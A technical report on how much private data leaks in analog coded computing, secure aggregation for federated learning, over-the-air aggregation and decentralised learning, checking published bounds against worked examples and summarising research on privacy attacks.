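This bound lacks the factor of ½ in the earlier one because a complex number has two real coordinates. For real data, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+2r^2/\sigma^2)$ is slightly tighter, but the two bounds are almost equal when the noise is large. With $\sigma=100r$, one server learns at most 0.00014 bits.

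### The published limit for a coalition

A coalition of $t+1$ servers has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for $s$ exactly. A coalition of $t$ servers has one more unknown than it has equations, but it can still remove part of the noise. If two members subtract one share from the other, $s$ cancels and only noise remains, which helps them estimate the noise in each share.

To bound the leakage, Soleymani and colleagues treat the coalition as a radio receiver with $t$ antennas. The antennas all pick up the same signal $s$, each with its own noise, and the noise at different antennas is correlated. If $K$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, then

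$$I \le \log_2\big(1+r^2\,\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1\big)$$

They set each diagonal entry of $K$ to $\sigma^2$ and every other entry to $-\sigma^2/t$. This matrix multiplies $\mathbf 1$ by $\sigma^2/t$, so $\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1 = t^2/\sigma^2$, and the published limit is

$$I \le \log_2\Big(1+\frac{t^2r^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The off-diagonal entries are wrong in most cases. For servers $a$ and $b$, the correct entry is

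$$K_{ab} = \frac{\sigma^2}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(\omega_a\bar\omega_b\big)^j$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. With exactly $t+1$ servers, the sum is −1 and the published entry is correct. With more servers, the sum depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are on the circle. Since the protocol needs at least $Dt+1$ servers, the published limit is correct for linear computations without spare servers, but computations of higher degree always need more than $t+1$ servers when $t$ is 1 or more. The error has no effect when $t=1$, because there are then no off-diagonal entries.

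### Testing it with five servers

To find the correct limit, suppose the secret rises by 1 but the coalition's shares stay the same. The noise must then fall by 1 at each of the coalition's points. Only one set of changes $c_1,\dots,c_t$ to the noise terms achieves this, and it satisfies

$$1+c_1x+\dots+c_tx^t = \prod_{a\,\in\,\text{coalition}}\Big(1-\frac{x}{\omega_a}\Big)$$

because both sides equal 1 at $x=0$ and vanish at the coalition's points. If the required changes are large compared with the noise variance $\sigma^2/t$, they are unlikely, and the shares reveal more about $s$. The limit is

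$$I \le \log_2\Big(1+F\,\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad F = t\big(|c_1|^2+\dots+|c_t|^2\big)$$

For two servers separated by an angle $\theta$ on the circle, the factor is $F = 6+4\cos\theta$. With five servers, $F$ is 7.24 for neighbours, which are 72° apart, and 2.76 for servers 144° apart. The published factor of 4 is too low for neighbours and too high for the other pairs.

Adjacent servers can learn more than the published limit. If $s$ is very close to $r$ or $-r$, with equal probability, and $\sigma=100r$, two adjacent servers learn about 0.00104 bits, compared with a published limit of 0.00058. If $s$ is spread evenly between $-r$ and $r$, its average square is $r^2/3$, and the pair stays within the limit. But three adjacent servers out of seven exceed their published limit for this same distribution.

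The gap widens quickly for larger coalitions. This table gives the factor $F$ for computations of degree 2, which need $2t+1$ servers.

| Colluding servers $t$ | All servers | Published factor $t^2$ | Factor for adjacent servers | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 33 | 57 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 | 478 | 1,255 |
| 10 | 21 | 100 | About 233,000 | About 1.85 million |

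The last column holds for any coalition of size $t$ and any number of servers. Each $|c_k|$ is at most the binomial coefficient $\binom tk$, so $F$ is at most $t\big(\binom{2t}{t}-1\big)$. A master can use this bound to guarantee a leakage limit without checking individual coalitions, but may then add much more noise than necessary. For ten adjacent colluders among 21 servers, $\sigma$ must be about 48 times the value the published formula prescribes for the same leakage budget.

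### Checking every coalition

Makkonen and Hollanti avoid this mistake by calculating the noise for secure matrix multiplication from the worst coalition of the chosen size. They conjecture that the worst coalition always consists of consecutive servers on the circle. If that is true, the master has to check only one coalition, because all groups of consecutive servers of that size are equivalent up to a rotation. Otherwise, it has to check 455 coalitions for three colluders among 15 servers, and about 10 billion for ten among 50.

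*Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) also takes the maximum over all coalitions. Its protocol splits the data into $k$ blocks so that the servers can process them in parallel. It chooses $k+t$ points on a circle of radius $\beta$, assigns the data blocks to $k$ of them and blocks of noise to the rest, and finds the polynomial that passes through all these values. Each server receives the value of this polynomial at one of the $N$-th roots of unity. To decode, the master reconstructs the polynomial of results from the outputs of $(k+t-1)D+1$ servers and evaluates it at the $k$ points assigned to the data blocks.

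For a coalition $T$, let $L$ hold the weights of the data blocks in the coalition's shares and $\widetilde L$ the weights of the noise blocks. The limit for one entry from each data block is

$$I \le \max_T\;\log_2\det\Big(I_t+\frac{r^2t}{\sigma^2}\,\big(\widetilde L\widetilde L^{*}\big)^{-1}LL^{*}\Big)$$

where $I_t$ is the identity matrix and $*$ denotes the conjugate transpose.

Soleymani and colleagues state this limit for every distribution of the data, but the formula assumes that the blocks are uncorrelated. With two data blocks, one noise block, five servers and $\beta=1.5$, the formula gives a factor of 20 for the most exposed server. If the two data blocks are identical, their contributions to that server's share add up and the factor is 28. Replacing $r^2$ with $kr^2$ gives a limit that holds for any correlations, because $k$ values of size at most $r$ have a total variance of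 at most $kr^2$, and the variance in any direction can't exceed the total.

The master can also trade privacy for accuracy by changing the radius $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the first server's point coincides with the first data point, so that server would receive the first data block with no noise. Increasing $\beta$ moves the data points away from the servers' points and lowers the calculated leakage, but also magnifies rounding errors during decoding. In a test with 15 servers and $\sigma=10^6$, the relative error in a matrix product rose from 0.003% at $\beta=1.1$ to 2% at $\beta=2$.

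*Basis Selection For Analog Coded Computing Under Differential Privacy Constraints* (Sharma, Borah and Harshan, 2026) shows that the master can also choose how much of each noise block every server receives. Decoding works as long as the noise is zero at the data points, so the master can change the noise weights elsewhere. In the five-server example, giving the first noise term 62% of the variance instead of half lowers the factor for adjacent servers from 7.24 to 6.85, without changing each server's total noise.

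Their method searches for weights that keep the shares small, and sets the noise level based on the worst coalition. They mainly measure privacy with *differential privacy*, which limits how much changing one record (here, one data entry) can change the probability of anything the coalition might see. This limit doesn't depend on correlations between the data blocks. They also run the search with mutual-information limits between 0.00001 and 0.01 bits.

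In tests with 15 servers and three colluders, the optimised weights gave smaller errors than the original protocol at the same privacy level. The search can stop at a local optimum, so better weights may exist.

A tighter range for the data would probably have improved accuracy much more. Sharma and colleagues set the noise for values up to 1,000, but draw the test data from a normal distribution with variance 1, which almost never produces a value above 6. The required $\sigma$ is proportional to the range, and the error bound for a squared computation is proportional to the range squared, so using a range of 6 would reduce the bound by a factor of about 28,000.

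### Noise that cancels only with exact arithmetic

The master recovers the exact answer only if the servers calculate with unlimited precision. In the example with 3 and 100, suppose each server rounds its result to three significant digits. The real parts become 10,600 once and −5,290 twice, and their average is 6.7 instead of 9. The noise still cancels, but the rounding errors don't. These errors are proportional to the large numbers the servers handled.

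Standard double-precision numbers have 52 bits after the leading one, or about 16 decimal digits. Soleymani and colleagues bound the error in $f(s)$ by

$$c\,(mt+r)^D\,2^{-52}$$

where $m$ is the largest noise term that the master allows and $c$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of $f$. The degree $D$ appears as an exponent because each server raises a share containing noise to that power. This table uses $r=c=t=1$ and $m=10\sigma$, so the correct answer is never larger than 1.

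| $\sigma$ | Leakage limit for one server, in bits | Error bound, degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 |
| $10^6$ | $1.4\times10^{-12}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.02 | 220,000 |
| $10^9$ | $1.4\times10^{-18}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 22,000 | $2\times10^{14}$ |

When the noise is large, reducing the leakage by a factor of 100 makes the error 10 times as large for degree 1, 100 times for degree 2 and 1,000 times for degree 3. When Makkonen and Hollanti multiplied random 36 by 36 matrices, the error grew in proportion to $\sigma^2$, which matches the pattern for degree 2. The error also increased with the number of colluders they protected against and the number of slow servers whose results the master ignored.

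The error bound assumes the worst-case noise, so typical errors are smaller. But it counts only one rounding per server, on the final result, while real servers round at every step.

The smallest leakage figures in *Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* depend on more numerical precision than ordinary hardware supports. In one example, Soleymani and colleagues calculate leakage of about $10^{-20}$ bits with an error of about 0.001, but they assume numbers with 200 bits of precision. Software can do arithmetic at that precision, but much more slowly.

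If a computer adds continuous noise and then rounds the sum, the rounding doesn't increase the leakage, by the data processing inequality. Soleymani and colleagues use this argument to extend their limits to floating-point numbers. But a computer draws its noise from a finite set of values. If that set contained only multiples of ½, a share of 7.2 would reveal that the fractional part of the secret is 0.2 or 0.7. Real noise generators use much finer steps, but the last digits of a share can still leak information that the formula leaves out.

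### The MNIST experiment

*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain* (2020) is an earlier version of the work on analog secret sharing. In it, Soleymani and colleagues train a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. They use four servers with $t=1$, and the servers' computation has degree 3. They report that the accuracy closely followed that of ordinary training, while each server learned almost nothing.

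They measure this with *distinguishing security*, the most that changing the secret can change the probability of anything a server might observe. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is not measured in bits. They report less than $10^{-15}$ for the data and $2\times10^{-14}$ for the model.

The noise level given for this experiment, $\sigma=10^{18}$, can't be right if the servers used double precision. Around $10^{18}$, consecutive double-precision numbers are 128 apart. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, adding a pixel value to noise of this size usually leaves the noise unchanged, so the share contains almost no trace of the pixel. If they lie between 0 and 255, the share contains little more than a hint of whether the pixel was bright or dark.

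The cubic computation would lose even more precision, because the servers' results would be around $10^{54}$, where consecutive representable numbers are about $10^{38}$ apart. Training couldn't have followed the ordinary model under these conditions. The values in the preprint's table of privacy and accuracy also fit noise levels of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$, not $10^{18}$.

The journal version of the table has a different mistake. Its middle column is labelled $10^{11}$ but the caption gives $10^{10}$. The leakage in that column matches $10^{11}$ but the error matches $10^{10}$, so the trade-off looks ten times better than it is.

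The journal version replaces the MNIST test with one on GISETTE, a set of 6,000 training images of the digits 4 and 9, with 5,000 features each. Accuracy closely followed that of ordinary training at $\sigma=5\times10^5$, a much more plausible noise level. At that level, the distinguishing security is at most $10^{-5}$ for the data and $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for the model. The introduction still gives the MNIST figure of $10^{-15}$ for the data, which is ten billion times smaller.

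The noise in the GISETTE test still provides strong protection against a single server. With values between −1 and 1, the limit on leakage is $5.8\times10^{-12}$ bits per entry, which adds up to 0.00017 bits over the dataset's 30 million entries. The servers also receive a new share of the model in every round, which can leak a little more about the data. Soleymani and colleagues add up the leakage about the model over the rounds, but their limit for the data doesn't include this extra leakage.

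Implementations of the protocol must use complex noise. The analysis assumes it, but the published training algorithm describes the noise matrices as real. With four servers, the roots of unity are 1, −1, i and −i. If the noise $n$ were real, two of the servers would receive $s+\mathrm{i}n$ and $s-\mathrm{i}n$, and each could read the secret $s$ from the real part of its share.

### Sharing over a finite field

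Secret sharing originally used whole numbers that wrap around at a prime $p$, as hours do on a clock. These numbers form a *finite field*. Each noise term is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $p-1$. This isn't possible with real numbers because there is no uniform distribution over all of them.

With $p=11$, the sum of the secret and the noise is equally likely to be any of the eleven numbers whether the secret is 3 or 7, so the share reveals exactly zero bits about the secret. The same holds for any $t$ servers together, wherever their points lie, because for each possible secret exactly one set of noise terms produces the shares they hold.

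But training uses real numbers, so the master must round them to whole multiples of some step size, and the result must stay within the field's range. With $p=11$, the field can represent the whole numbers from −5 to 5. Squaring 3 gives 9, which wraps around to −2. This *overflow* gives a completely wrong answer, whereas floating-point rounding changes the answer gradually as the noise grows.

Overflow is more likely when summing over large datasets. If the data have variance 1 and the master rounds them to sixteenths, each row adds an average of 256 to the diagonal entries of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the data matrix. A prime near $2^{25}$ can represent numbers up to about 16.8 million, so the sum overflows after about 65,000 rows in one block.

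Soleymani and colleagues compared *Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* with the finite-field protocol it extends on datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, using 64-bit numbers for both. The analog protocol's relative error hardly changed with the number of rows, but the finite-field protocol's error jumped once the dataset passed a certain size, which was larger for larger primes. Their analog training protocol also kept working on datasets where CodedPrivateML, a finite-field method, did no better than random guessing.

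These comparisons hold the number of bits fixed, which favours floating point. A designer who knows the size of the data can choose a prime large enough to rule out overflow. In the GISETTE computation, each result is a sum of at most 30 million products of three numbers. If each number has 8 bits and a sign, the sum stays below $2^{49}$, so a 50-bit prime is large enough. More precise model parameters would require a larger prime.

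The main drawback is that the servers would need slower arithmetic, because the product of two 50-bit numbers doesn't fit in 64 bits. For low-degree computations, analog sharing is attractive if a tiny leak is acceptable and the servers' hardware is fast at floating-point arithmetic. For higher degrees, the finite field leaks nothing and may also need fewer bits. In the GISETTE test, the cube of the noise level is already about $10^{17}$, which exceeds the range in which double precision can represent every whole number.

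Analog sharing can also tolerate larger coalitions. In *Analog Multi-Party Computing*, Liu, Soleymani and Mahdavifar (2023) remove the trusted master and have each participant share its own data with the others. They point out that perfect privacy in an earlier finite-field training protocol strictly limits the number of colluders. Their protocol uses differential privacy instead and allows all but one participant to collude, three times as many as the earlier protocol allows.

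It achieves this by keeping the degree low when participants multiply two secrets, $x$ and $y$. They prepare shares of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $ab$, and then reveal only $x-a$ and $y-b$. The product follows from

$$xy = ab + a(y-b) + b(x-a) + (x-a)(y-b)$$

Once the two differences are public, the participants can compute this expression using only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so they never multiply two shares together. With real numbers, $x-a$ reveals a little about $x$, because $a$ can't be uniform over the whole number line.

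## What leaks when only the sum of the updates is visible?

Even with secure aggregation, the sum the server sees can reveal something about each participant. How much it reveals depends on how well the other updates obscure that participant's update.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three participants have the updates 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Before training, each pair agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One member of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

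| Participant | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +35 (with B), +80 (with C) | 19 |
| B | 7 | −35 (with A), +61 (with C) | 33 |
| C | 2 | −80 (with A), −61 (with B) | 61 |

The messages add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the true sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. If C colludes with the server, they can remove the masks 80 and 61 but not 35, so they learn only that A and B's updates add up to 11.

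Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, define security against a coalition of the server and up to $T$ participants as

$$I(\text{all updates};\ \text{coalition's view}\mid\text{sum},\ \text{coalition's own updates}) = 0$$

They also calculate the minimum communication and randomness needed to meet this condition. Each participant has to upload only one message the size of its update. Together, the $N$ participants need random keys totalling $N(N-1)/(N-T)$ times that size, and must exchange the same amount of data to set them up. For $N=20$ participants and $T=10$ colluders, the factor is 38, whereas giving every pair its own full-length mask would take 190. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) imposes the same kind of condition when some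 participants drop out, using the sum of the remaining participants' updates.

Both conditions treat the sum as already known, so they don't limit what it reveals. The sum would reveal nothing about any one update if the updates were uniformly random over the whole field, but real updates are far from uniform. If each of the three updates in the example had to lie between 0 and 9, a sum of 25 would mean that each was at least 7.

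### The other updates as noise

Elkordy and colleagues bound this leakage by treating everyone else's updates as noise. Suppose that in some direction all $N$ updates are independent and normally distributed with variance $P$. For someone trying to learn one update, the other $N-1$ act as noise with variance $(N-1)P$, and the Gaussian formula gives

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{P}{(N-1)P}\Big) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$$

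The variance cancels out, so the sum leaks the same amount of information in every direction in which the updates vary. The number of such directions is $d^*$, the rank of the gradient's covariance matrix. With 20 participants, the leak is 0.037 bits per direction, or 37 bits in total when the rank is 1,000.

Real gradients aren't exactly normal, so the theorem has a second term. For one round of FedSGD with batch size $B$,

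$$I_{\text{priv}}^{(t)} \le \frac{d^*}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

The constant $C$ depends on how far the gradients are from normal. The proof has three steps:

1. The leakage is the differential entropy of the sum of all $N$ updates minus that of the other $N-1$.
2. Rescaling both sums to the same variance produces the first term. What remains is the difference between the entropies of the two rescaled sums.
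3. The first of these entropies can't exceed that of a normal distribution. The second can fall short of it, but a version of the central limit theorem for entropy shows that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/((N-1)B)$, because $(N-1)B$ gradients go into that sum.

This version of the theorem requires the gradient's coordinates to be independent after a linear transformation that removes their correlations. A second version requires a log-concave distribution instead of independence, and its correction shrinks at the same rate.

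Larger batches reduce only the correction, because they make every participant's update less variable by the same factor and so leave the ratio of signal to noise unchanged.

### Coalitions and dropouts

Participants who collude with the server can subtract their own updates from the sum, and those who drop out contribute nothing to it. $N$ in both terms therefore counts only the honest participants whose updates are included in the sum.

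| Honest participants in the sum | Main term per direction, in bits | At rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 161 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Many systems select only some of the participants in each round, which barely changes the total leakage. Each participant takes part less often, which Elkordy and colleagues suggest reduces the total, but each sum contains fewer updates and so reveals more about each one. With 100 participants and rank 1,000, the main term is 7.25 bits per participant per round if everyone takes part. If the server picks 20 at random, it is 37 bits for each participant chosen, or an average of 7.4 bits over all 100.

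### What the experiments measured

Elkordy and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 participants and estimated the leakage with MINE. They tested groups of 2 to 50 and models with about 8,000 to 90,000 parameters. The table shows their percentages converted back to bits using their entropy estimates for single images.

| Experiment | Reported leakage | Percentage of | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
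| FedSGD, MNIST, over 20 participants, batch of 32 | Under 2% per round | One batch | Under 363 |
| FedSGD, CIFAR-10, same setting | Under 5% per round | One batch | Under 2,245 |
| FedSGD, MNIST, batch of 16 | About 4% per round | One batch | About 363 |
| FedSGD, MNIST, batch of 256 | Under 1% per round | One batch | Under 1,452 |
| FedSGD, MNIST, trained to 85% accuracy | 0.11% in total | All 1,200 images | 748 |
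| FedAvg, MNIST, trained to 85% accuracy | 0.058% in total | All 1,200 images | 395 |

The leakage fell as the number of participants grew, and rose more slowly than the size of the model. Both results match the theorem.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Elkordy and colleagues conclude that larger batches reduce leakage, and report that the percentage of a batch's entropy that leaks falls in inverse proportion to batch size. But the entropy itself grows in proportion to batch size, so the total number of leaked bits stays about the same and is spread over more images.

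FedAvg leaked about half as much as FedSGD by the time the model reached 85% accuracy, because it needed fewer rounds. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg with an extra penalty in the loss, leaked 0.057% of the information in a participant's 1,200 images. These totals are small fractions of a participant's data, but one of them, 748 bits, is more than the estimated 567 bits in a single image.

For a single round of FedAvg, Elkordy and colleagues report leakage below 0.1% of a participant's dataset with more than 20 participants. Elsewhere they give 0.8% for 20 participants with a batch size of 16 and 0.3% with a batch size of 256, so one set of figures may have a misplaced decimal point. A larger problem is that they generated samples by reshuffling each participant's images without changing the images themselves. Every FedAvg update used all of the images, so the estimate measures what the sum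 reveals about their order, not their content. The totals at 85% accuracy don't have this problem, because that test drew a new dataset for the participant each time.

Elkordy and colleagues also ran a gradient-inversion attack on the sum. As the number of participants increased, the reconstructed images got worse at almost the same rate as the estimated leakage fell. This test used one attack, on the first round of training.

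In another experiment, they added differential-privacy noise to the sum. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. With two participants, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 5,000 to 5 reduced the estimated leakage from 0.234% to 0.056%. With 1,000 participants, it fell only from 0.046% to 0.034%. The noise also reduced accuracy, from above 90% at $\varepsilon=5{,}000$ to below 50% at $\varepsilon=10$. The server added the noise after receiving the exact sum, so the noise protects only against people who see the result later.

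### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. If one participant's update has ten times the variance of the others in some direction, the other 19 hide it less well, and the leakage in that direction rises from 0.037 to 0.31 bits. When Elkordy and colleagues gave participants different mixes of classes, or handwriting from different people, the estimated leakage still fell as more participants joined. These results support the general trend, but not the exact limit for an unusual participant.

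Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that their model of gradients assumes a smooth loss, which excludes networks with ReLU. In those networks, a neuron that doesn't fire for any example in a batch has a gradient of exactly zero. Suppose one neuron fires only for a rare diagnosis, and that for each participant, one of the neuron's gradient coordinates is zero 99% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of a million values. If one of 20 participants has a nonzero value, there is an 83% chance that the other 19 all have zero. The sum then equals that participant's value exactly, although the server may not know whose it is. On average, the sum leaks about 0.18 bits about each participant's coordinate, five times the main term.

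If the nonzero values were continuous, the leakage would be infinite for any number of participants. The theorem's first version requires only that the fourth power of each coordinate has a finite average, which holds in this example. The theorem therefore needs another condition, such as finite differential entropy, to rule out gradients that are often exactly zero.

Elkordy and colleagues extend the one-round limit to many rounds by multiplying it by the number of rounds. This also requires the participants' updates to remain independent of each other once the earlier sums are known, which holds if every round uses fresh data but not if participants reuse their records. Suppose two participants hold the numbers 3 and 6. One round reveals their sum, 9, and a later round reveals the sum of their squares, 45. Together these determine both numbers, though not who holds which. Given the first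 sum, each number determines the other, so neither can serve as independent noise in the second round.

### Can the sum protect an unusual record?

Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which the sum reveals part of one participant's update. Of four participants, only one has an update that is nonzero in the last quarter of its coordinates, so the server can read that part of the update directly from the sum. They argue that this rarely happens when everyone's data come from the same distribution, because the updates then vary in the same directions.

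Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), later studied the worst case in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. They prove that the sum can provide differential privacy only if each possible record's gradient is a linear combination of the gradients already present. Otherwise, adding the record moves the sum in a direction that no other data could produce. The condition is likely to fail in large models. For example, 50 participants with 1,200 images each have 60,000 gradients in total, too few to cover every direction in a model with 89,610 parameters.

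Zhang and colleagues note that gradients in large networks tend to concentrate in a small subspace, so a new record may not stand out much. But checking this would require access to the individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. Even when the condition holds, ordinary batch sampling isn't enough. Batches can be chosen in only finitely many ways, which limits the sum to finitely many values, and changing one record can produce a value that was impossible before.

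They therefore conclude that participants still need to add noise. They tried to reduce the amount by choosing random weights for the records and adding noise only in directions where the update varied too little. This gave better accuracy than ordinary batch sampling with equal noise in all directions, at the same level of privacy. But the most accurate method was to compute the gradient on all of a participant's data and add equal noise in every direction, without using the randomness in other participants' updates.

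*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can deliberately create the conditions for a leak and infer information about one participant's data, no matter how many others contribute to the sum.

An honest-but-curious server can also learn a lot from a single round. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, gave the server two candidate updates and asked which one a participant had sent. The server simulated 25,000 updates to estimate how the sum of the others' updates would vary, then chose the candidate that better fitted the sum it saw. On ADULT, a dataset of census records, with a 210-parameter model and 60 to 90 participants, both types of error could be as low as 0.5%. Going from 60 to 90 participants improved privacy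 only slightly. The server was even more accurate on handwritten digits, with a 7,850-parameter model.

This result is compatible with the theorem's small limits. For 60 participants and a rank of at most 210, the main term allows a leak of about 2.5 bits, and distinguishing two equally likely candidates requires only one. In the normally distributed example with 20 participants and rank 1,000, two typical candidates differ by about ten standard deviations of the combined noise, so the server would almost never confuse them. Each direction reveals little about the update, but the server can combine the evidence from all 1,000 directions.

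The server already had the correct update as one of its two candidates, and Ngo and colleagues chose the most distinguishable pair they found among thousands of simulated updates, so the attack's success doesn't mean that a server can reconstruct data from the sum. The two candidates could also come from different datasets, so the test doesn't measure how well a server can detect one record, despite the paper's title.

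### Sums over different groups

A server can learn more if the group of participants changes from round to round. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that the server can then apply simple linear models to the sums to infer properties of a particular participant's data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a collaboration between pharmaceutical companies in which the group can stay fixed. A malicious company might detect that someone trained on a certain molecule, but it can't tell which company did as long as all of them take part in every round.

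*FedAttr* uses sums over different groups to identify participants who trained on watermarked text without permission. The server estimates one participant's update by taking the average sum for groups that include that participant and subtracting the average for random groups that don't. Within five rounds, the method identified every offender with no false positives. The limit on how much each estimate can leak shrinks as the groups grow, but a yes-or-no answer about someone's training data requires only one bit.

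That limit covers the noisy estimate that the server passes to the text's owner, but the server sees all the sums. If three updates satisfy A + B = 9, A + C = 3 and B + C = 6, then A, B and C must be 3, 6 and 0. *FedAttr* requests at least two sums for every participant in each round, which is usually enough to solve for every update exactly. Secure aggregation protects each sum separately, but it can't stop the server from combining them.

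*Asymptotically Optimal Secure Aggregation for Wireless Federated Learning with Multiple Servers* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide the sum from the server as well. Each participant divides its gradient into secret shares for several servers. Each server adds up its shares and returns the result, and the participants combine these results to recover the sum. No single server learns the sum, but every participant does, so a curious participant can still try to extract information from it.

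### Adding updates over the air

Radio can do the adding without masks. In over-the-air aggregation, each participant encodes its gradient in the strength of a radio signal, and all of them transmit at once. The signals add up on the way, so the server receives

$$\frac1N\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n g_n + \xi\Big)$$

where $c_n$ is the random fading of participant $n$'s signal and $\xi$ is thermal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* extends the theorem of Elkordy and colleagues to this setting. If the received signals all have variance $P_i$ in direction $i$, the main term becomes

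$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d^*}\log_2\frac{NP_i+\sigma^2}{(N-1)P_i+\sigma^2}$$

With 20 participants, $P_i=1$ and no thermal noise, the bound is again 0.037 bits per direction. If the thermal noise has variance 19, equal to the combined variance of the other 19 participants' updates, the bound falls to 0.019 bits. Its general form also allows participants to have different data distributions.

In experiments on handwritten letters, the channel's fading and noise lowered the estimated leakage for every number of participants tested, up to 100. The estimates come from running MINE on each layer of the network separately and adding the results, which ignores any dependence between layers. The comparison is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

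Channel noise protects participants without any effort on their part, but they don't control how much there is. A better receiver would reduce the noise and increase the leakage. Several antennas could increase the leakage even more, because each would receive a different mixture of the signals. A server that knew the fading on every path and had at least as many antennas as there were participants could usually separate the updates, though some noise would remain.

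## What changes when there is no central server?

Without a server, no participant automatically receives everyone's updates. But each node sends its model to its neighbours, so any curious neighbour can try the same attacks as a curious server. Researchers disagree about whether removing the server improves privacy, partly because they study different algorithms and compare them with different kinds of server.

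### What a neighbour can work out

In gossip averaging, each message is a whole model, so a curious neighbour can work out a node's gradient only if it knows the node's model parameters from just before the latest training step.

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) describes three situations in which a neighbour can know the model a node started from. In the first round, all nodes usually start from the same model. Once training has converged, all the models agree again. In between, a neighbour can calculate the starting model if it is also connected to all the node's other neighbours, because the starting model is the average of the models they sent in the previous round.

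Suppose a node and its two neighbours sent the values 6, 3 and 0 for one parameter, so the node's average is 3. The node trains with a step size of 0.1 and sends 2.6. A neighbour that received all three values can calculate that the parameter moved by −0.4, so the gradient was 4. It can then run the same gradient-inversion attack a server could. The neighbour doesn't need a map of the network, because it can try different groups of senders and check whose average is closest to the new message.

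Sparse networks make that attack harder but create another problem, because each model mostly reflects the data of nearby nodes. In a chain of five nodes, the fifth node's update has a weight of only 1/54 by the time it reaches the first. Pasquini and colleagues tested how well a curious node could tell whether a given image was in its neighbours' training data. The node did better than a participant in federated learning, who sees only the average of everyone's models, but the difference disappeared once the decentralised models converged. Adding links made each model less specific to its neighbourhood, but also gave curious nodes more messages to combine.

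They conclude that decentralised learning protects users less well than federated learning does, and that a curious node with enough connections is as powerful as a curious server. The second conclusion assumes that nodes can choose their own neighbours. A malicious node with those connections can also send a model that cancels the other neighbours' contributions and sets the victim's next model to any value the attacker chooses.

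### Reconstructing data from distant nodes

A curious node can also learn about nodes it never hears from directly. For example, the three nodes in a line from the start of this report hold 3, 6 and 0. In the first exchange, the first node receives the middle node's 6. In the second, it receives the middle node's new value, which is 3. Since this is the average of 3, 6 and the third node's number, the first node can calculate that the third number is 0.

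*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) describes a general attack for this setting. Every message is a weighted sum of the nodes' original values, so an attacker who knows the weights can write each message it receives as a linear equation and solve the system. The weights depend only on the network, so the attacker can tell before the protocol starts which nodes it will be able to reconstruct. It cannot reconstruct some nodes. For example, if two nodes occupy equivalent positions relative to the attacker, their values always arrive with equal weights and the attacker learns only their sum.

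In random graphs and Facebook friendship networks, a single attacker could often reconstruct data from many nodes beyond its neighbours. The best predictor of an attacker's success was its number of neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

Training is harder to attack because the gradients change every round, adding new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues therefore treat each node's gradient as a constant plus random variation, and estimate the constant by least squares. With 31 nodes in a line and the attacker at one end, they obtained informative reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images from up to 28 steps away. The attack worked up to 26 steps away with a small convolutional network on MNIST.

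The conditions in these tests favoured the attacker. Each node had one image, the attack began when the model was close to convergence, and the learning rate for the convolutional network was 0.000001, which kept the gradients almost constant. Faster learning made the attack less effective. But the tests show that distance alone doesn't hide a node's data. Methods that average several times between gradient steps are easier to attack, because the gradients stay fixed over several exchanges.

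### The least a coalition can learn

Plain averaging leaks more than necessary. A better protocol might reveal only the final sum, but *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a coalition can sometimes split that sum into parts. Removing the coalition's nodes from the network may leave the honest nodes in several disconnected groups, called *honest components*, and the coalition learns the sum of the updates in each one.

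Suppose a coalition separates the honest nodes into a left group and a right group. A protocol that always gives the exact total must then reveal the left group's sum to the coalition. If the messages the coalition receives from the left group were compatible with two different sums, say 11 and 12, the protocol would produce the same total in both cases and be wrong in at least one, because the right group receives information from the left only through the coalition.

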